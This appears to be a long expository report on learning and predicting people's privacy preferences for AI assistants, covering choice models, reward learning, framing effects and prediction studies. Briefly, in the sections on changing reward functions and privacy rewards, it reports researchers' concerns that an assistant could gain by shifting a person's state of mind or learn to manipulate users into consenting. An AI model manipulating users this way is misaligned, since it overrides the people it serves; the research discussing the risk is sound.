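$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} p(a, b)$$

In this formula, *A* is the set of options and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of comparisons in which *a* beats *b*, averaged over the hidden conditions. An option scores well if it beats the others often on average.

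Suppose a phone owner can share her exact location, her approximate location or nothing. On the 60% of days when she is travelling, she prefers exact to approximate and approximate to nothing. On other days she prefers approximate to nothing and nothing to exact. In a log that doesn't record whether she is travelling, exact wins 60% of comparisons against each of the other two options. Approximate wins 40% against exact and 100% against nothing, an average of 70%, so the learned reward function ranks approximate first. If exact and approximate had been the only options, it would have ranked exact first.

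Comparisons also leave out how much is at stake. Suppose sharing a location with a group of friends is worth $1 to someone nine times out of ten, but the tenth time an abusive former partner is in the group and sharing does $50 of harm. Sharing wins 90% of the comparisons, so the model ranks it above not sharing, although its average value is −$4.10. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the correct ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with an unlimited number of them. The problem is milder when hidden conditions add the same kind of random variation to every option, because the learned ranking then usually matches the ranking by average value. Asking people how much each option is worth to them would help in principle, but the values they give for their data depend on whether they answer in cash or goods.

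The former partner's presence is a circumstance, so an ordinary utility function can account for it once the system records it. Recording the starting gift card also corrects the predictions, but the engineer still has to choose among the three values in the table. Several kinds of model are more flexible than a single score per option, and they differ in how much of this problem they solve.

### Scores that depend on the other options

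In the ordinary logit model, adding an option to a menu never changes the relative chances of choosing the existing options. Brandimarte and colleagues found a privacy choice that breaks this rule. Students released more answers for publication when they could also answer privately, although every student who had a single box to tick gave permission to publish.

A model in Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, can represent this. Each option *z* on the menu *C* raises or lowers the utility of every other option *x* by an amount *u*ₓ𝓏:

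$$P(x \mid C) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{z \in C \setminus x} u_{xz}\right)}{\sum_{y \in C} \exp\left(\sum_{z \in C \setminus y} u_{yz}\right)}$$

Suppose students publish half of their answers and skip the rest. A private option is then added, and almost nobody uses it, but students now publish three-quarters of their answers. The odds of publishing rather than skipping rise from 1 to 3. The model can account for this change if adding the private option raises the utility of publishing by 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) more than it raises the utility of skipping.

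The model has *n*(*n* − 1) − 1 parameters for *n* options, which is 5 for three options and 89 for ten. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from menus of a single size can't determine them. A log of permission requests that offer only "share" and "withhold" is therefore not enough, just as it couldn't refute the model in which Alice incurs a penalty for each comparison that her choice of blog reveals. The two models have the same form, since in both an option's utility is a base value plus an adjustment for each alternative. Cummings and colleagues recommend the penalty model partly because researchers could estimate its parameters from choices. But researchers couldn't tell from the estimates whether another blog on the menu changes how much Alice likes the one she reads or changes what she reveals by reading it.

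Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, describe options by features such as price, so their model can also predict choices among new options. It replaces the usual fixed weights *θ* with weights that depend on the average features of the menu, *x*_C:

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{\exp\left([\theta + A x_C]^{\top} x_i\right)}{\sum_{j \in C} \exp\left([\theta + A x_C]^{\top} x_j\right)}$$

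The matrix *A* describes how the menu's average on one feature changes the weight of another. In a set of hotel bookings, people who saw more hotels on sale were willing to pay more, although the sale signs may not have caused this. Similarly, people might mind a request for their phone number less when every restaurant on the page makes one. With five features, the model needs 30 parameters, which is a lot to learn from one person's restaurant bookings.

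Neither model can reproduce the gift-card result if its only input is the menu, because both groups chose between the same two cards. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) deliberately excludes another framing effect by requiring that the order of the options make no difference, so its neural networks couldn't learn that students prefer whichever type of Bitcoin wallet is listed first. A designer could add the starting card or the list position as a feature, but that brings back the frame term and the need to choose a neutral frame.

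### A range of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to learn a distribution of possible utilities for each option. In the simpler version, every option has a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns a probability to each value on a fixed list. It suits the long tail of high valuations that Lin found, and it could also represent the two peaks in the hypothetical gift-card surveys, which a single bell curve can't.

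These models need choices at several prices. If 30% of a group of shoppers give up $2 for anonymity, the group's valuations could have a mean of $1.48 and a standard deviation of $1, or a mean of −$0.62 and a standard deviation of $5. Shoppers would rarely turn down $5 for their data in the first case, but would do so much more often in the second.

The spread can be a warning that something is missing from the log. Siththaranjan and colleagues measure the share of the variation in utility that the recorded features explain, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested this measure on comparisons of chatbot answers, some of which people had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The share was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but 0.53 for the combined data, even though the model's input didn't include the standard people had used. A low share for a privacy log would suggest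 that something unrecorded was affecting the answers, but it wouldn't identify the cause, which could be the recipient, the page layout or a second person using the same account.

A system can also use the range of values to be more cautious. When Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, the share of test cases in which the model preferred a harmful answer fell from 32% to 13%, and the model remained as accurate about helpfulness. A privacy assistant could share data only when a pessimistic estimate still favored sharing. This would protect the person with the abusive former partner if the data showed how bad the rare case was. But if the spread comes from framing, a system that uses the pessimistic estimate is adopting whichever frame makes people most protective. That may be a good policy, but it is the designer's choice rather than something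 the model has learned about the user.

Sometimes a spread of values just means that people differ. Tomlinson and Benson describe the *mixed logit* model, which divides the population into groups with their own fixed preferences:

$$P(i \mid C) = \sum_m \pi_m \, \frac{\exp(\theta_m^{\top} x_i)}{\sum_{j \in C} \exp(\theta_m^{\top} x_j)}$$

Here *π*ₘ is the relative size of group *m*. Such a mixture can make the population's choices seem to depend on the menu even when no individual's preferences do. It can't explain the gift-card gap, because random assignment should have given both sets of shoppers about the same mixture.

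### Preferences that go round in a circle

A model with one score per option can't represent Omar's circular preferences among keeping his location data, $50 and six months of Netflix. If each of his preferences is equally strong, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three options the same score and predicts an even split between any two.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a second component to the difference in scores:

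$$s(i, j) = \underbrace{r_i - r_j}_{\text{ranking}} + \underbrace{v_i^{\top} W v_j}_{\text{cycle}}$$

The chance that *i* beats *j* again follows the logistic curve. Each option has an ordinary score *r* and a vector *v*. The matrix *W* is skew-symmetric, so swapping *i* and *j* changes the sign of the second term but not its size. In two dimensions the vectors can be points on a circle, and each option then has an advantage over those up to half a turn ahead of it. If Omar's three options sit a third of a turn apart, each has an advantage of 0.87 over the next one and beats it 70% of the time.

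An earlier version, the General Preference Model, has only the second term. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) showed that it could learn cyclic preferences, which the Bradley-Terry model can't represent. Huang and colleagues prove that it can have trouble when one option beats everything in a cycle. Suppose Omar could keep his data and also receive $50, which he would prefer to his three other options. If those three are represented by evenly spaced points in two dimensions, the new option's advantages over them always add up to zero, so it can't beat them all. With the ranking term, the new option can beat all three if it has a score of 2 and they each have 0. On a standard benchmark for reward models, the combined model improved accuracy by 1.23% with a small language model, so cycles don't seem to have been the main source of error there.

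To find a cycle, a system needs comparisons for every step in it, preferably from one person. Pooling answers from three people with different but consistent rankings can also produce a cycle, and Huang and colleagues cite the variety of human preferences as a reason for their method. The model also gives each pair of options a single probability, so it can represent Omar's cycle, but not a shopper whose choice between the same two cards depends on which one she already has.

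It is also unclear how an assistant should act on a cycle. Huang and colleagues train language models towards a Nash equilibrium, a way of choosing that no alternative would beat more than half the time. For Omar's three options, that means picking each a third of the time. Varying a chatbot's answers like this may be harmless, but few people would want an assistant to decide at random whether to sell their location history.

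### Preferences that change with a person's state

People who had just read about privacy disclosed less in Marreiros and colleagues' experiment. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a way to write this down. A person has a cognitive state *θ*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. If *s* is the situation and *a* the system's action, the total reward as the person experiences it is

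$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

A further function gives the probability of each new situation and cognitive state, given the present ones and what the system does.

Suppose sharing Priya's shopping history is worth $1 to her when she is relaxed and costs her $2 when she is guarded. A model with these two states could predict both that she is ordinarily willing to share and that she refuses after reading the news. To learn this model, a system would need to observe her many times and have some record of what changed her state between choices. Studies of privacy choices have rarely followed individuals that closely.

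The model still doesn't determine whether to make a disclosure that can't be undone, because Priya's reward function ranks sharing higher when she is relaxed and withholding higher when she is guarded. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* when no course of action is best under every reward function the person might come to have. They point out that making *θ* an input to one large reward function doesn't help, because someone must still decide which state's preferences to use when evaluating each event.

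We can't make that decision from the mathematics, since the same equations may describe very different histories. Priya may have become guarded after learning that the shop had leaked her data, which is a good reason to follow her later preference, or after reading an alarming story about an unrelated company. Carroll and colleagues are mainly concerned that a system may gain by changing the person's state, which makes the choice of objective even more important.

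### Privacy as an explicit reward

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, propose that an assistant should learn a reward function for privacy directly. Their paper sets out a design and doesn't test it. The reward *R*(*C*, *a*) measures how much the user would value the assistant taking action *a* in context *C*, which consists of the five parameters of contextual integrity. A positive number means that the benefit to the user outweighs the privacy risk. Because the assistant is unsure of *R*, it takes the action with the highest expected reward given the history of interactions *H*:

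$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{P(R \mid H)}\left[R(C, a)\right]$$

After each piece of feedback *f*, the assistant updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid H, f) \propto P(f \mid R, C)\, P(R \mid H)$$

Explicit feedback includes commands, ratings and choices between two versions of a response. Implicit feedback includes ignored recommendations, queries reworded to be less specific, and permissions the user has already given to other apps.

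In Zhang and colleagues' example, a user asks for a restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant says it could make a more personal suggestion for such an important occasion if it read the user's past conversations. The user declines, and when they later want a quick lunch, the assistant doesn't ask again.

The assistant's request mentions the occasion and the benefit before it asks for access. The user might have answered a plainer request differently, but neither *C* nor the update includes the wording. Existing permissions raise the same problem, because many may be defaults that the user never changed. A correction most naturally belongs in the first term of the update, which could become *P*(*f* | *R*, *C*, frame). A "yes" on a form with the box already ticked would then count for less than a "yes" on a blank one. The assistant would need to know how much less, which requires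 assumptions about human error that it can't infer from behaviour alone.

The design draws on *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a person and a machine both try to increase the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. If people form their preferences while answering, they don't know the reward either. Zhang and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded for obtaining consent could learn to manipulate people into it, and they call for interfaces that present choices neutrally. But even a neutrally worded page has to list the options in some order, and that order also frames the choice.

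Researchers have trained working systems on simpler privacy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes CI-RL, a method used to train a language model on about 700 invented examples with a reward based on contextual integrity. The reward depends on whether the output includes certain strings of text and leaves out others. The trained model made substantially fewer inappropriate disclosures and remained useful.

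*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) instead bases its reward on human judgments. Its 599 participants saw pairs of messages that an AI agent might send in an invented situation. They marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or left out something necessary, chose the better one and explained why. During training, a language model acting as judge read these answers before comparing the agent's new messages. The table gives the results for one small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B.

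| Training | Leaked something | Left out something necessary | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| CI-RL's string-matching reward | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Judge that sees people's answers | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

String matching reduced leaks partly by making the agent say less, while the judge that saw people's answers reduced them without this effect. The comparison may somewhat overstate that judge's advantage, because the AI judges that scored the final results were also guided by human answers.

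This reward represents what strangers consider appropriate in a story, which may differ from what a particular user wants. The strangers themselves agreed on only 78% of the labels for leaks. To limit the effects of presentation, Tamber and colleagues showed the AI judge each pair of messages in both orders and had participants give their own answers before reading an AI-written comparison that might have influenced them. But the experiments varied the kind of reward, not the wording of the questions, so they don't show whether different wording would have produced a different agent.

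A user could also write the rules down. Kim, Yang and Jung (2026), in *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention*, gave small language models four written policies, such as one that allowed health information but not contact details. They then tested requests that would normally be appropriate but that the policy forbade. In 51% of these cases for one model and 74% for another, the policy did not change the model's behavior. Some of those cases were probably harmless, since the measure also counts requests that the model refused both with and without the policy. Adjusting the models' internal activity made them follow the policies much more closely, in one case cutting the rate of forbidden disclosures from 41% to 4%. But this solves a different problem, because it assumes that the user already has a policy and can state it.

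### Testing rewards for framing

None of these privacy projects seems to have learned a reward from the same people under two frames. The closest tests come from reward learning on other subjects. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) includes a survey in which 15 people rated how harmful two chatbot requests were, each in two equivalent wordings. Rewording moved the average rating by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale, but the change was statistically significant for only one request. Only about two participants shifted by 15 points or more, so they must have moved much further than the rest.

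In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compared examples of behaviour in simple simulated environments. Changing the question they answered changed both their preferences and the reward function that a system learned from them. The researchers treat this as an opportunity, since some questions led to a more accurate reward, which they could check because they knew the correct reward for each environment. Nobody has a correct reward for privacy, so a question that made people's answers fit a model better might only make those answers more uniform.

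The learned reward function can also be sensitive to framing. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten reward models built for chatbots and found that their scores when asked for the best answer were not simply the reverse of their scores when asked for the worst. An assistant that used such a model might rank the same disclosures differently depending on whether its designer had asked for the most or the least appropriate one.

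A direct test would fit a reward function to people's privacy choices under one frame and then predict the same people's choices under another. The gift-card data allow a crude version, with different people in each group. A model fitted to the choices of the women who started with the anonymous card would predict that about half of the other women would choose anonymity, but only a tenth did.

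## How well can models predict one person's privacy decisions?

An assistant doesn't need a full account of someone's preferences if it can usually predict their answers. Researchers test this by hiding some of a person's answers from a model and counting how many it predicts correctly. The results depend heavily on the information the model has about the person, which may be a label, questionnaire answers or a record of past decisions.

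### Types and questionnaires

The best-known user model in privacy research sorts people into only three groups. Alan Westin, who ran more than thirty privacy surveys between 1978 and 2004, asked people whether they agreed that consumers have lost all control over how companies collect and use personal information, that most businesses handle it properly, and that existing laws and practices protect consumers reasonably well. He called people who gave the worried answer to all three "fundamentalists", people who never gave it "unconcerned", and everyone else "pragmatists".

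Woodruff, Pihur and colleagues (2014), in *Would a privacy fundamentalist sell their DNA for $1000*, tested whether Westin's types predict what people say they would do. Each of 884 Mechanical Turk workers imagined three situations from a set of 20. In one, a marketing company offered $1,000 and free genetic testing for the rights to all the person's medical records, present and future. Participants rated how likely they would be to accept, then rated it again assuming a particular outcome would follow. Westin's types did not correlate with either set of ratings. Regrouping people by their answers to Westin's three questions did not predict the ratings significantly better, and personality and demographics were at best slightly more useful.

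These ratings were hypothetical, but Woodruff and colleagues also cite Malheiros and colleagues, who found that the types did not predict what people disclosed online. One likely reason is that Westin's statements are about companies and laws, so they measure what a person believes about those more than how much they mind a disclosure. Someone can think businesses are careless with data without being bothered by it, or trust the law and still refuse to sell their DNA.

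Longer questionnaires have not helped much. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine language models could predict the answers that 1,000 people had given to seven to ten questions about sharing data, using descriptions drawn from five earlier surveys about AI and chatbots. A description could include the person's age, education, experience with AI and general attitudes to privacy, but none of their past decisions about sharing. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of answers when given a person's experience and attitudes, and 36.3% when given no information about them.

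Random guessing would score below 50% on these questions, because participants answered on scales of four or five points, or from 0 to 100, where a guess within 15 points counted as correct. A more useful comparison for the 40.4% is a method that always predicts the most common answer to each question, which scored 48.8%. That method has an unfair advantage, because it uses everyone's answers, including those of the person it is predicting. Still, the result suggests that knowing how people in general answer helps prediction more than knowing one person's attitudes. When Flemings and Annavaram also counted a guess one step away on a five-point scale as correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.7% with the description and 62.3% without it.

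### Learning from past decisions

Researchers have mostly built privacy assistants that learn from people's decisions. Wu, Knijnenburg and Kobsa's *Improving the prediction of users’ disclosure behavior* describes early work on location sharing by Sadeh and colleagues, who found that people had trouble setting their own privacy preferences and that learning algorithms could help them do so more accurately. Flemings and colleagues recount that researchers working on phone permissions later grouped users with similar preferences into profiles, which they used to help choose an individual's settings. These profiles create a privacy risk because users have to upload their decisions to a central service.

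Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, predicted each person's decisions from their own record and those of similar people. The 203 participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided which data it could share for tasks such as planning a trip or filing taxes. They could answer "always share" or "never share", or say yes or no for this occasion and have the assistant ask again next time. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini model a description of each person, some of their past answers, and recommendations from an algorithm that looks for people with similar records.

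The combined model predicted held-out "always" and "never" answers from 181 of the participants with 85.1% accuracy. Always predicting "share" would have scored 69.3%, but it would have released everything that people wanted to withhold, whereas the model released 15.2% of it. Without any past answers, the model's accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than always predicting "share". Answers about one to four earlier tasks raised it to 77.7%. A person's past answers were therefore far more useful than their age, education, experience with AI or stated concerns.

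Wu and colleagues' test left out requests that people answered with a yes or no for that occasion only, which the researchers did not count as preferences to predict. These made up about 55% of the answers when the assistant asked for data that a task really required. Flemings and Annavaram used 200 of the same participants but kept all four possible answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly predicted 42.7% of the answers from descriptions alone. Both tests drew on the same survey, but they differed in the number of possible answers, the choice of requests and the information about each person, so the gap between 85.1% and 42.7% is weak evidence of which model is better.

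Wu and colleagues also measured how uniform people's answers were within one area of life. About 85% of people either allowed or refused every request concerning entertainment, compared with between 32% and 44% for shopping, finance and travel. Mixed answers can still be consistent. In finance, participants who gave them often shared things like their savings goals but withheld bank account numbers. People were about as uniform about smart homes as about entertainment, yet the model was least accurate for smart homes, at 80.1%. Each participant answered only 20 questions across eight areas, so the model may often have had no other smart-home answer from the same person to learn from.

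For one participant whose answers varied widely, the model was right only 49.0% of the time. This person was generally willing to share smart home, travel and health data but tended to refuse for social life, finance and shopping. The researchers suspect that the model saw more answers from one group of areas and wrongly applied them to the other. If so, the person's preferences were regular, and a separate setting for each area would have described them quite well. A low score can result from too few recorded answers or a poor model as easily as from unstable preferences.

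### A fixed preference in a changing context

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CIDER*, state the assumption behind this kind of prediction as an equation:

$$\mathbf{y} = f(p, c)$$

Here *p* is a person's privacy preference, which nobody can observe directly, and *c* is the context. The result **y** is a list of yes-or-no answers called a disclosure boundary. Like an ordinary utility function, *f* accounts for context but has no term for chance or for how the questions are framed. A model that relies on it will therefore treat a slip, or a reaction to the order of the questions, as part of what the person wants.

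In one study, 169 participants each judged about ten stories in which someone shares private information in a way that breaks ordinary norms. In one story, John tells Emily about a traumatic event in Michael's life while Emily and Michael are competing for a job. Participants imagined being the sender, the subject or the recipient, and some learned that an AI assistant would send the message. For each story, they said whether they would be comfortable with each of nine versions of the message, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. A model then had to predict the nine answers for a new story.

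GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy, 72.45%, after seeing six of a person's earlier boundaries. Without them, it scored about ten points lower, at 61.87%. About half of all answers were "yes", so always giving the same answer would be right about half the time. A stronger baseline is a rule that accepts only the kinds of message most participants accepted, regardless of the person or the story. Based on the reported acceptance rates, this rule would score about 62%, so GPT-5.4 did no better than the rule when it lacked a person's history.

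Guo and colleagues also compared people's answers directly and found that one person's answers about two different stories matched 64% of the time on average, while two people's answers about the same story matched 59% of the time. Knowing the person was therefore slightly more informative than knowing the story, but neither was enough on its own. The 64% does not measure test-retest agreement, because the stories differed.

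The other models in the study were GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Ministral 3 8B, three Llama models and four Qwen models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.98%, close to the top result. GPT-5.4 improved by almost four points when it could read the earlier stories and messages rather than only labels for how detailed and identifiable each message was. Several smaller models did no better with the extra text, or did worse. In *PrivacySim*, by contrast, larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference. Models released since these tests may therefore predict better from a record of past decisions, but there is less reason to expect them to predict much better from a questionnaire.

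Strong models also make mistakes by relying too heavily on norms. In one story, a coach told a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. The participant accepted all nine messages, but GPT-5.4 predicted that they would reject all of them because a coach has a duty of confidentiality. It made this prediction even though it had identified the participant as broadly comfortable with sharing other people's information.

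### Reasoning from one decision to another

A language model can predict a decision without showing which past decisions it relied on. Flemings and colleagues designed a system, ARIEL, to make that connection explicit. It checks for *entailment*, which here means that a past decision implies the same decision about a new request. For example, someone who gave a bank their full Social Security number to open an account should also be willing to give the bank part of it for the same purpose.

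ARIEL describes every request by the five parameters of contextual integrity and then works as follows:

1. A language model sorts the possible values of each parameter, apart from the subject, into levels. Data goes from least to most sensitive, for instance, and recipients go from most to least trusted. The model bases the levels on the user's past decisions and fills the gaps with general norms.
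2. When a new request arrives, ARIEL finds the past requests that differ from it in at most one parameter.
3. The language model assigns a level to each of the two differing values.
4. If the user approved a past request, the approval carries over to a new request at the same level or lower. If they refused it, the refusal carries over to a new request at the same level or higher.
5. Each decision that carries over counts as one vote, and the majority wins. If there is a tie, or no votes at all, ARIEL asks the user.

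If *R*′ is the past request, *R* the new one, and ≤ means "at the same level or lower", the rule in step 4 is

$$(R', \text{approved}) \Rightarrow (R, \text{approved}) \;\text{ if } R \le R' \qquad\qquad (R', \text{refused}) \Rightarrow (R, \text{refused}) \;\text{ if } R' \le R$$

Suppose a restaurant asks for a diner's phone number to confirm a booking. ARIEL has ranked her data from least to most sensitive: name, email address, phone number and card number. It finds four relevant decisions, all about confirming a booking.

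| Past request | Her decision | Vote on the phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Card number, same restaurant | Approved | Share, because a card number is more sensitive |
| Phone number, a less trusted restaurant | Approved | Share, because she trusts this restaurant more |
| Email address, same restaurant | Refused | Withhold, because a phone number is more sensitive |
| Name, same restaurant | Approved | None, because a name is less sensitive |

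ARIEL shares the number by two votes to one. If the levels are right, the diner contradicted herself when she gave the restaurant her card number but not her email address, and ARIEL treats the refusal as a mistake. But the levels may be wrong for her, perhaps because marketing emails bother her more than the risk of a restaurant misusing her card. Or she may have become stricter last week, which the vote can't reflect because old and new decisions count equally. Flemings and colleagues mention that ARIEL could ask the user whenever the votes conflict.

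Of 20 ARIEL errors examined, ten came from incorrect levels, five from assigning a value to the wrong level, and five from past decisions that contradicted the new one. In one case, a user had refused to share bank details with a finance app for making transactions, but approved sharing them when the request gave no purpose. Guo and colleagues' data suggest that such reversals are common. In about a fifth of their boundaries, the person accepted a more detailed message after rejecting a less detailed one, or became more accepting on average as detail increased. A similar share broke the expected pattern for identifiability.

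A single set of levels can also be too simple. Flemings and colleagues give the example of someone who considers their income more sensitive than their Social Security number when dealing with a parent, but less sensitive with a friend. No single ordering of data types fits both cases, although an ordinary utility function could fit both.

The tests of ARIEL used two surveys in which people had judged whether various disclosures were acceptable. One covered smart home assistants, with a sample of 500 people, and the other covered student data, with 302 people. The system received 60 of each person's judgments and predicted ten more. The scores below are F1 scores for approvals, which combine the share of predicted approvals that were correct with the share of actual approvals that were predicted. A perfect score is 100. In plain prompting, the language model receives the same 60 judgments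 and predicts the other ten directly.

| Survey and model | Plain prompting, all requests | Plain prompting, only requests ARIEL answered | ARIEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.8 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| Smart home, GPT-5 | 79.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| Smart home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| Education, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9 | 78.7 | 84.1 |
| Education, GPT-5 | 74.0 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
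| Education, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 84.0 |

Flemings and colleagues emphasize that ARIEL reduced the error, measured as the distance from a perfect score, by up to 40.6%. But in that comparison ARIEL answered 1,603 of the 3,020 education requests, while the prompted model answered 2,961. On the requests ARIEL answered, it scored 0.1 to 5.4 points higher than plain prompting. Most of the improvement with these three models therefore came from identifying which requests to leave to the user. This is useful because the prompted models rarely indicated that they lacked the information to decide. Flemings and colleagues also tested a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. ARIEL raised its score by 13 points on one survey and 17 on the other, but again answered far fewer requests.

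The user's past judgments affected the models' scores much more than the method of reasoning did. On the smart home requests, the three larger models scored about 80 when they could see the user's history and between 27 and 49 when they had no information about the user.

### The limit that inconsistency sets

No model can reliably predict an answer that the person would not reliably repeat. We can work out how much this matters if we assume that each answer is an independent draw, as in the logit choice model. Let *q* be the probability of the answer a person is more likely to give to some request. The best possible prediction is that answer, and it will be right with probability *q*. If we ask the same question twice, the person gives the same answer both times with probability

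$$r = q^2 + (1 - q)^2$$

This *r* is their test-retest agreement. Solving for *q* gives the highest accuracy that any model could reach:

$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2r - 1}}{2}$$

If a person repeats 80% of their answers, a model could predict at most about 89% of them. Prediction can be more accurate than repetition because chance can affect both of the answers a person gives, and a prediction is compared with only one.

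The formula assumes that the person is equally uncertain about every request. Suppose instead that they are certain about 60% of requests and toss a coin for the other 40%. They will still repeat 80% of their answers (all of the certain ones and half of the rest), but the best possible model will now be right only 80% of the time. Every other mixture with the same average agreement falls between these two cases, so

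$$r \;\le\; \text{best attainable accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2r - 1}}{2}$$

The lower limit holds because *q* − *r* equals (2*q* − 1)(1 − *q*), which is never negative when *q* is between a half and one. The upper limit holds because the square root curve bends downwards, so requests with mixed levels of agreement have a lower average accuracy than uniform requests with the same average agreement.

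| Share of answers the person repeats | Best attainable accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% | 60% to 72% |
| 70% | 70% to 82% |
| 80% | 80% to 89% |
| 90% | 90% to 95% |

None of the four recent studies reports how often participants gave the same answer to an identical request, so we don't know how close the models came to the limit. An accuracy of 72% could be close to the limit if people repeat 60% of their answers, or well below it if they repeat 90%. By the same formula, a model can predict 85.1% of answers correctly only if people would repeat at least 75% of them under the same conditions. For an accuracy of 72.45%, the minimum is 60%.

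### Why a good score does not show stability

The words "under the same conditions" matter because answers given on the same day are often not independent. Suppose Priya is relaxed on half of all days and agrees to every request, and is guarded on the other half and refuses every request. A model given four of her answers from one day will predict the fifth perfectly. But her answers to the same question on two randomly chosen days will match only half the time, so an assistant that learned from Monday's answers would be right only about half the time when acting for her on other days.

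All four studies tested models on answers from the same survey that supplied the information about each person. The researchers could therefore test whether a person's answers formed a pattern, but not whether the pattern would last. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their data came from a single session, and Flemings and colleagues knew of no public dataset that follows people's privacy preferences over time. In the long-running consent surveys, many people who refused a request later agreed to it, which is some reason to expect models to be less accurate after a few months.

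The framing of the questions also stayed the same. Wu and colleagues asked participants about their privacy concerns before the permission questions, to make them think more carefully about privacy. Any extra caution this caused would have affected all the answers alike, so it would not have counted as an error. An assistant that learned from these answers might withhold more data than a user would want if they had not just been thinking about privacy.

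Framing can even change how predictable people are. Wu, Knijnenburg and Kobsa analysed an experiment in which 493 people responded to 31 requests from an app that recommended other apps. The app asked 19 questions about the participants themselves, such as their income, and made 12 requests to track activity on their phones, such as location and web browsing. Half of the participants saw the personal questions first, and the rest saw the tracking requests first. The same algorithm predicted 92.03% of answers in the first group and 88.99% in the second.

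The algorithm made more accurate predictions for participants who began with the personal questions, most of which people were happy to answer. The researchers had expected the opposite, because answers to the tracking requests varied more and so should have been more useful for early training. But participants who began with the personal questions gave less varied answers to both kinds of request, and may have fallen into a habit of agreeing. This made them easier to predict, so the algorithm may not have learned any more about what they wanted. A designer who chose the order of requests to maximise accuracy could end up encouraging that habit.

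A stricter test would change how requests are framed, leave a gap of several months, and repeat some requests exactly. Researchers could then compare the model's accuracy with how often each person gives the same answer to a repeated request.

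## Which preference should an assistant act on when choices conflict?

When a person's choices conflict, an assistant's designer needs a standard for deciding which of them counts. Predicting what the person will choose doesn't provide one. A model can predict fairly well which gift card a shopper will end up with from the card she started with, but an assistant that follows the prediction gives her whichever card the researchers happened to hand her first.

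Suppose Maya would keep whichever gift card she started with, and last time she started with the $12 identified card. She gives restaurants her phone number when the booking page has already filled it in, but withholds it when the box is empty, as it was yesterday. She has told her assistant never to let businesses track her or have her number. She also believes that restaurants keep numbers for years. The one now asking deletes them after the meal, and if she knew this she would share. Five standards give these answers:

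| Standard | Gift card | Phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Her latest choice | $12 identified card | Withhold |
| Her choice with full information | Whichever card she starts with | Share |
| The choice she makes under every frame | No answer | No answer |
| Her stated policy | $10 anonymous card | Withhold |
| The norms of the setting | Either card, if she agrees | Share, to confirm the booking |

Following the latest choice lets people change their minds without having to justify themselves. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She may have changed her mind after careful thought, or this may be the kind of lapse she wanted help avoiding, and her two requests don't show which. In privacy decisions, a "yes" is also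 harder to undo than a "no". If Maya has a 10% chance of agreeing each time a request appears, and the assistant obeys every answer, there is about a 65% chance that her number will have been shared after ten requests.

An assistant might act on the choice a person would make with full information, since people who misunderstand a disclosure may not be choosing what they want. But nobody has observed that choice, so the assistant has to guess it, which gives it a lot of room to overrule the person. It could explain the facts and let the person choose again, but how it explains them can also influence the choice, and merely mentioning privacy can make people more guarded. Full information doesn't resolve the gift card conflict, because the shoppers already knew what both cards offered.

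### Choices that hold under every frame

Bernheim and Rangel propose to follow a person's choices where they agree and to accept that there is no answer where they don't. Option *x* is "unambiguously chosen" over *y*, written *x P\* y*, if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available:

$$x\,P^*\,y \quad\text{if}\quad y \notin C(X, f) \;\text{ for every menu } X \text{ containing both, and every frame } f$$

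Here *C*(*X*, *f*) is the set of options she is willing to choose from menu *X* under frame *f*.

These comparisons can't form a circle, provided that she would choose something from any menu. If they did, we could offer her every option in the circle at once, and she would have to pick something she supposedly never picks when one of the others is available. Omar's preferences among his location data, $50 and six months of Netflix were circular, but he must take something when offered all three. If he keeps his data, he no longer unambiguously chooses Netflix over it, and the circle is broken. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any standard that settles more comparisons than this one must sometimes overrule a choice.

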